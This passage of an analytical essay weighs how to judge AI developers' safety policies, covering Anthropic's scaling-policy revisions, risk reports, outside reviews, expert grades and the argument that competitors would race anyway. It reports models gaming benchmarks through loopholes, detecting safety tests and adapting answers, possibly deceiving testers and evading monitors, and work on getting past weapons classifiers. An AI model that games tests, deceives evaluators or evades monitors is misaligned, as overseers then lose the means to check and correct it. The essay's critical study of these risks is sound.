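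The best remedy is to settle how the policy is described, and the standard for judging it, before the release. A medical trial that measures 20 outcomes may well show an improvement in one of them by luck, so leading journals expect researchers to register beforehand which outcome will count. A developer could likewise record which tests it ran, what it left out, what result would have stopped the release and what it would later count as a failure. This record would keep lawyers from redescribing a careful developer's policy to fit an accident, and keep a careless developer from defending itself with generalities.

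Anthropic publishes some of its safety goals with target dates, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of old goals. In February 2026, the company gave itself until January 1, 2027, to build an internal method for getting past its biological and chemical weapons classifiers. The method had to match all the participants in its public reward program combined. Anthropic reported success in October. It graded its own work, but anyone can compare the reported result with the original goal.

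A standard is less useful if the company can rewrite it. Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again on July 8. Under the July wording, steady progress doesn't cross the threshold, even if it would have been far slower without AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) later found it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold by July 15, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. Anthropic explained that it wants to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, which has proven hard to define. A company should be free to correct a bad definition, but outsiders can still judge each model by the definition that applied when testing began.

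Companies also have a reason to choose vague descriptions in the first place, so somebody else should decide how much detail they must record.

### From a dangerous ability to a safeguard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a good example of a current framework. Version 3.4 covers four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research.

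For known weapons, Anthropic asks whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use something catastrophic. If so, it promises to maintain protections, including the classifiers, controls on which trusted users can bypass them, rewards for people who find weaknesses, and security against theft of the model. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report that explains how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer make the final decision.

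None of these steps for known weapons involves a number. Anthropic says it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm, but it doesn't define "significantly".

Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes numbers. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. These numbers measure what AI can do, but Anthropic never states a probability of catastrophe that it would accept.

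The company also states its conclusions about risk in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from misaligned actions by the company's models "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

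Words like "low" can hide large disagreements about risk. In 1951, American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. If one reader takes "low" to mean 1 in 10,000 and another takes it to mean 1 in 100, the word describes both the careful developer and the careless one.

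### Risk reports and outside checks

A risk report is more useful when it is structured like a safety case, because readers can then look for the weakest step in the argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case about misalignment into eight main claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately evade the company's oversight. Several of the other claims depend on this one. Anthropic treats not having seen severe misbehavior as evidence that there is little of it, which is reasonable only if the models couldn't have hidden it.

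Anthropic also had one of its own models, Mythos 5, review the report using internal documents. According to the iXBT article, the model's review described the report as mostly candid, but with one section more reassuring than the full record allowed and the most informative incident left out. Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair. It deserves credit for that, but it would be odd to rely on a model's review of a report about whether that model can be trusted.

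Human reviewers have worked under very different conditions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the "very low" rating in its February 2026 report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR's November assessment drew on extensive internal data, much of which remains unpublished. In a reply reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that helping competitors go faster would increase the danger.

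Anthropic's framework requires a full outside review when a report covers models that have crossed the automated research threshold and its public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review at other times, though the results may stay private. The company also promises a roughly annual audit of whether it followed its main procedures, but it could pass that audit even if the procedures didn't work.

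Outside tests make companies easier to compare. On December 1, 2026, the start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker with 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited loopholes to get a good score 0.8% of the time, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8% of the time. Tests like these can show large differences in common faults, but they can't measure a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. Still, frequent cheating is a reason to worry about how a model would behave when more is at stake.

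Incident disclosures often leave gaps that outsiders can't fill. After Anthropic answered Rep. Casar's questions about its 2026 test incidents, his office sent a follow-up letter listing questions the company had not fully answered. These included which models and dates its search had covered and whether anyone had warned the company beforehand.

### Grades from outside experts

The Future of Life Institute combines much of this material into grades. For its July 2026 index, seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey of the companies. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the overall grades and the grades for two of the six areas.

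| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The Future of Life Institute's ranking of AI companies is probably informative, since the experts saw the same kinds of evidence for every company. But the overall grade also covers present-day harms and openness, so a company could raise its grade without making a catastrophe less likely. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not published a safety framework, and the institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the experts all agreed on a C or some gave a B and others a D.

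The experts also couldn't grade what companies had not disclosed. They considered evidence up to June 3, before the break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic's disclosure that its classifiers had been off for eleven months. Their letter grades also don't correspond to probabilities. The institute recommends that Anthropic replace its verbal thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk, which would help only if someone can estimate the numbers.

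### What if nobody can estimate the odds?

The careful developer's policy is better than the careless developer's because it carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe rather than a 1 in 100 chance. If nobody can estimate such chances for real companies, it may be impossible to judge them by their policies.

Häggström gives several reasons to doubt that testing can supply the figures. No finite set of tests can cover every situation in which a model will be used, and users kept finding new abilities in models such as GPT-4 for many months after release. If a model passes 30,000 tests drawn at random from real use, its failure rate is probably below 1 in 10,000, by the rule of three. But if the tests exclude a kind of use that makes up 1% of real use, the model could fail every time in those cases, and its overall failure rate could be about 1 in 100.

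Häggström also argues that tests are circular if a model can deceive its testers. We can trust the results only if the model isn't able and inclined to deceive us, which is part of what the tests are supposed to find out. He concludes that the procedure is, strictly speaking, useless. That goes too far, because a model can hide an ability but can't easily fake one. If it designs a working pathogen in a test, we can trust that result, though we should doubt reassuring ones.

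Anthropic acknowledges in its framework that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. In December 2026, OpenAI said that newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* news feed.

Anthropic replies that its case doesn't rest on tests alone. It argues that a model trying to cause serious harm from inside the company would probably have to make many attempts, and that the company's monitors would catch at least one in time. If the monitors had only a 10% chance of catching each of 50 independent attempts, they would have about a 0.5% chance of missing them all. But a model that had learned to avoid the monitors could do so every time, so the attempts might not be independent.

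The company also defended its flexible thresholds when it stopped specifying tests in advance in 2024. It said that fixed tests might miss new dangers or be stricter than necessary, and that the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to say how wide a safety margin to leave. This is a good reason not to rely on one fixed test, but it gives little reason to be confident that the remaining risk is low.

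A better answer to the objection is that not knowing the odds is a reason for caution. Suppose a developer thinks its risk is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. Its overall risk is the average of the two, about 1 in 200, much closer to the careless developer's figure. Even if it is 90% sure of the lower figure, the average is about 1 in 900. A developer therefore can't treat its most hopeful estimate as its risk merely because nobody has proved it wrong. Häggström similarly puts the burden of proof on developers.

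Even if the 50% and the 90% are guesses too, we can still compare some policies without them. If two companies are alike except that only one regularly checks whether its classifiers are running, that company's policy is safer whatever the odds are. But we can't tell from this kind of comparison whether the safer policy is safe enough.

### Numerical targets in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation regulators set a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that are far too rare to count. They based it on past accident rates. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and roughly a tenth of those involved the aircraft's own systems, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft might have about 100 system failures that could destroy it, and allowed each a hundredth of that rate.

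Engineers check this by estimating how often individual parts fail and combining the figures, rather than by flying an aircraft for a billion hours. If two independent devices each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 10 billion.

For software, aviation standards require more rigorous development and checking where an error would do more damage. They don't assign errors a probability, because a programming error is present from the start and causes trouble whenever the right conditions arise. AI developers could cite this as a precedent for choosing safeguards without estimating probabilities, but an aircraft maker also needs a regulator's approval before the plane carries passengers.

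Boeing classed a false activation of the 737 MAX's new flight-control software as a "major" hazard instead of a "catastrophic" one because it assumed that pilots would quickly counteract it. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Settling a hazard's description in advance doesn't make it correct, but here it let investigators identify the assumption that failed.

Nuclear regulators also calculate risk by combining the failure rates of parts, and American regulators use a benchmark of one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. By the end of 2011, commercial reactors worldwide had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and at least five had suffered severe core damage (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima), or about one per 2,900 reactor-years. The comparison is rough, because most of those reactors were outside the United States and the three at Fukushima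 failed together, but it suggests that calculated risks can be too low.

AI developers can't yet calculate the chance of a catastrophe in this way, but they could set numerical targets for smaller failures that happen often enough to measure, such as monitors missing planted attacks. If Anthropic had promised beforehand to keep unauthorized access below one in 100,000 test runs, the rate its first search found, about one in 23,500, would clearly have missed that target.

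## Does it excuse a developer that competitors would take the risk anyway?

A developer that misses its safety targets, or never sets any, can still argue that its competitors would have taken the same risk with less care. People at the leading AI companies often give this reason for building systems they think might kill everyone.

A burglar can't excuse himself by pointing out that another burglar was on the way to the same house. A careful AI company has a better argument, because it claims to make things safer than they would have been without it. Its defense has three premises:

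- Other companies will build dangerous AI whether or not this one takes part.
- The total risk is lower if this company takes part.
- A company ought to do whatever has the best prospects, given what others will do.

If all three are true, the company is right to take part, even though its own models might cause the catastrophe.

### A defense that concedes a great deal

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a cautious version of this defense in November 2025, when he left the funder Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic design the character of its models. He thinks a leading AI company is unusually well placed to study dangerous behavior in the most capable models, publish what it finds, set an example for competitors and argue for regulation. He weighs these benefits against the company's part in speeding up the race and the danger of its own models. He judges that Anthropic is good for the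 world in expectation, but he is less sure of this than he would like.

Carlsmith thinks this technology has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic could well be the company responsible. He also thinks nobody has an adequate plan for *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people. The best plan he knows of is to get lucky, or to have less capable AI systems solve the safety problem quickly, although people may not be able to trust or check their work.

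He doesn't believe that the medical and economic benefits currently justify the risk. He thinks the only viable reason for a company to try to build superintelligence now is that somebody else might build it anyway. He would prefer enforceable agreements that nobody build it until researchers understand much better how to build it safely. His case for Anthropic therefore depends heavily on the first premise.

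### Leaving and staying

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on September 8, 2026. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes his public statement that neither company is acting responsibly. He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the danger but believe they have to get there first because nobody else will act responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that no private company should take, and argued that taking it would require extraordinary confidence that there was no better course. He thought the break-in at Hugging Face had made agreements to slow down more realistic.

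Coxon said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He expected competitive pressure to lead to corner-cutting later, and thought excessive fear of OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead.

Two colleagues agreed with him about the danger but stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He considers the risk from present models low, and said Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet to make superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that developers continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are racing less responsible competitors. He stays because he hopes his research will make extinction less likely. He also signed an open letter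 in favor of slowing down. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies joined such a call in July.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reject the defense altogether. They argue in *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, on the book's website, that no team could build superintelligence with anything like today's methods without causing a catastrophe. They think Anthropic looks responsible only because observers compare it with other AI companies. They say a company that really believed it had to race should be begging world leaders to end the race.

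Much of this disagreement is about facts. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a careful company is hardly safer than a careless one, and the second premise fails regardless of ethics. Coxon and Carlsmith both want companies to hold back, but Coxon seems more hopeful that they could agree to do it. The ethical disagreement is mainly about whether someone who thinks no company should be in this position may help one that is. Carlsmith thinks they may, and that it can be right to do safety work even at a company that does more harm than good. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* similarly compares Coxon, who decided that this reasoning didn't justify staying, with Hubinger, who decided that it did.

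Money could influence these judgments too. Coxon left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares. Carlsmith decided to accept shares for the time being but acknowledged that they might bias him. Neither choice shows who is right, but the defense relies on guesses about competitors, often made by people with a financial stake in the answer.

### Total risk with and without the company

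Suppose that without the careful company, its competitors would build superintelligence with a 20% chance of catastrophe. If the company joins the race, it has a one in four chance of getting there first, and its own system would carry an 8% risk. The total risk is then 0.25 × 8% + 0.75 × 20% = 17%. (These figures are far higher than 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000 because they cover the whole race instead of one release.)

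| What happens | Risk if the company is first | Risk if a competitor is first | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company stays out | – | 20% | 20% |
| It joins, and competitors carry on as before | 8% | 20% | 17% |
| It joins, and its research makes competitors safer | 8% | 16% | 14% |
| It joins, and everyone hurries | 12% | 24% | 21% |

The defense works in the second and third rows but fails in the last. Even if the company's own risk stayed at 8%, its presence would do no good if it raised its competitors' risk from 20% to 24%. Nobody can estimate these risks to within four percentage points, so Carlsmith has good reason to be unsure.

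The 20% in the first row is uncertain too because, as Carlsmith points out, it depends on what Anthropic's staff would be doing if the company didn't exist. If many of them would be working on safety at other companies or advising governments, the risk without Anthropic might be lower than 20%.

A developer that is no more careful than its competitors can't use this defense. If its own risk were also 20% and it didn't affect anyone else's, the total would stay at 20%, and its only excuse would be that someone else would have taken the risk anyway.

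### When every company reasons the same way

Several companies may each believe they are the careful one, and they can't all be right. The next table shows the total risk facing a company that is right, assuming a small danger remains even if everyone holds back.

| | Competitors hold back | Competitors go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The company holds back | 2% | 20% |
| The company goes ahead | 8% | 17% |

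People often compare the AI race to a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each player does better by going ahead whatever the other does. The comparison may fit companies that care mostly about profit. But a company that cares only about avoiding catastrophe should go ahead only if it expects its competitors to. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, in which everyone does best if all cooperate, but nobody wants to cooperate alone.

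With these numbers, the company should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its competitors will too. If they would hold back only because it did, a chance above one in six is enough. A company that sincerely relies on the competitor defense should therefore be eager for an agreement it can verify. If it lobbied against one without a good objection to the terms, we could reasonably doubt that safety was its main reason for racing.

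Zhao tested the reluctant rescuer's rule by asking what would happen if everyone followed it. The rule "Go ahead if your competitors are less careful" does badly here, because companies that all consider themselves more careful than their competitors will all go ahead, even though they could have had a risk of 2%. Carlsmith considers a similar argument and replies that some developers intend to go ahead whatever anyone else does, so a developer that chooses as if for everyone has no influence on them.

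The argument that competitors would take the risk anyway is a good reply to a rule that every company must stop regardless of what the others do. It is less convincing against a rule that a company should hold back if enough others will, and should try to bring that about. A company can follow this second rule without letting a reckless competitor take the lead, and without deciding that it is more virtuous than everyone else. We can then judge a particular release by what competitors are likely to do, and the company's wider policy by whether it makes a joint slowdown more likely.

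There is a little evidence that companies can slow down. Nolan reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated the 2026 test incidents. But OpenAI said it had begun training a much more powerful model on August 28, so the pause hardly took it out of the competition.

### Risks that nobody may impose

One could object that some risks are wrong to impose whatever others do. Bernard Williams described a chemist, George, who needs work and is offered a job at a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more eagerly. Williams thought this didn't settle the matter, because George has a special responsibility for what he does himself.

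In the example above, the careful company lowers the total risk from 20% to 17%, but 2 percentage points of that 17% come from its own system, so it has a 1 in 50 chance of being the company that kills everyone. Someone who agrees with Williams might think no company should take that risk, even if refusing leaves the world in more danger.

An absolute ban of this kind is hard to defend to the people it is supposed to protect. If the only options are a 17% risk and a 20% risk, each of them is better off if the company joins. The ban would keep the company from being complicit, but it would leave them at greater risk.

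But contractualists judge principles that apply to everyone, and people could reasonably reject a principle that lets every company race when a general rule of restraint would cut the risk to 2%. Their complaint is then against the whole industry, including a careful company that helps to keep the race going. Carlsmith similarly says that a wiser world would not allow any company to build superintelligence now, but he doesn't conclude from this that Anthropic should shut down alone. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race anyway, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

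The competitor defense can therefore excuse a company for taking part only if it tells the public how dangerous the race is and supports efforts to stop it. A company that does neither helps create the conditions it cites as an excuse.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic once rejected the excuse that competitors would take the risk anyway. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It added that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous, because that reasoning could start a "race to the bottom". The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state whose reckless development was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it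 could afford a pause.

By May 2025, the policy had a footnote with a much wider exception. Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of ability without equivalent protections. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

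In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer promises to follow those recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the responsible ones could no longer do useful safety research. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

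| Version | When Anthropic promised to pause or delay | What it could do if competitors were less careful |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever safety measures fell behind | Loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Whenever required safeguards were not ready | Lower the required safeguards |
| 3.4, July 2026 | In two situations that depend on competitors | Go ahead, with an explanation in its risk report |

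The two situations in version 3.4 concern only models that cross the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

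These promises don't cover the situation that people who use the competitor defense usually describe, a close race in which one competitor is careless. In that situation, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause. If it goes ahead largely because competitors pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. The report must compare the company with its competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. These conditions are useful because they require Anthropic to make the competitor defense explicitly.

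OpenAI gave itself a similar option in the framework it published in April 2025. If it can confirm that another developer has built or released a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, it may relax its own safeguards. It must first judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

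OpenAI's conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2025 footnote, which applied even before a competitor had built anything dangerous. But being slightly more careful than the least careful company is a weak standard if that company keeps becoming less careful. Several companies could also relax their safeguards one after another, each correctly judging that its own change made little difference.

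### When stopping becomes expensive

Parfit's three tests of a disposition have different implications for a company that promised to stop and now finds stopping costly. Suppose the promise has brought the company $20 billion through the trust of customers and staff, but will bring nothing more, and that breaking it would cost less than keeping it.

| Test of the promise | Stopping costs $5 billion | Stopping costs $50 billion |
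|---|---|---|
| The company reasonably expected it to pay when making it | Stop | Stop |
| The company still has reason to think that making it paid | Stop | Go ahead |
| Having made it pays now | Go ahead | Go ahead |

Only the first test, which Gauthier gave up, always requires the company to keep its word. Under the second, the answer depends on how expensive stopping has become, which the company partly controls. Anthropic's 2023 promise to plan its finances for a pause would have helped keep that cost down, but version 3.4 contains no such promise. Nolan reports that by September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Investors who pay that much will probably make a long pause harder to afford.

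Anthropic's stated reason for changing its policy is the world's safety rather than its own profits, so we can apply the same tests to the risk of catastrophe. In the earlier example, stopping alone would raise the total risk from 17% to 20%. If the promise had already lowered the risk by one percentage point, perhaps by encouraging other companies to write frameworks, it would still fail both later tests.

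Even if going ahead is safer, a promise to pause gives other people a claim to have it kept. Normally, only the person who received a promise can release the one who made it. If a pause would endanger the public, the public has a good reason to release Anthropic from its pledge, but Anthropic made that decision on the public's behalf.

### Honest updating or an empty promise?

Anthropic can fairly say that it never presented its policy as final. The 2023 version allowed changes with the board's approval and public notice. In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said that it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings over more than two years. It also said that, when it made the change, it had not yet had to choose between pausing and falling behind.

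Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, argue that honesty about a company's constraints is better than commitments it won't keep. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments, but that breaking them openly now shows more integrity than breaking them silently later. This openness is a strong point in Anthropic's favor, because if it was never going to pause alone, regulators are better off knowing that.

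The case against the revision is that Anthropic withdrew the promise in the situation where it mattered most. A commenter in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that if the promise had always depended on competitors, the original text could have said so, and calls the change massive. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought best. Every company has that freedom, but the original promise was meant to require Anthropic to pause in some situations.

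Anthropic had already discussed competition in 2023 and decided that it was no excuse, much as Gauthier's farmer took into account the chance of bad luck before promising to help. Anthropic could say that AI has advanced faster than it expected and that regulation hasn't kept up. Those would be better reasons for a revision than the existence of competitors alone.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who said the new system avoids "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to change course when he heard the Sirens, and the rope would have been useless if he could have untied himself whenever the song seemed convincing.

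The revision was honest, but it removed most of the assurance the promise had provided. A conditional promise could restore some of that assurance without requiring Anthropic to stop alone. Anthropic could name the competitors whose restraint it requires, state what they would have to do, and let an outside body decide when they had done it. Under version 3.4, Anthropic itself decides whether the evidence about its competitors is strong enough.
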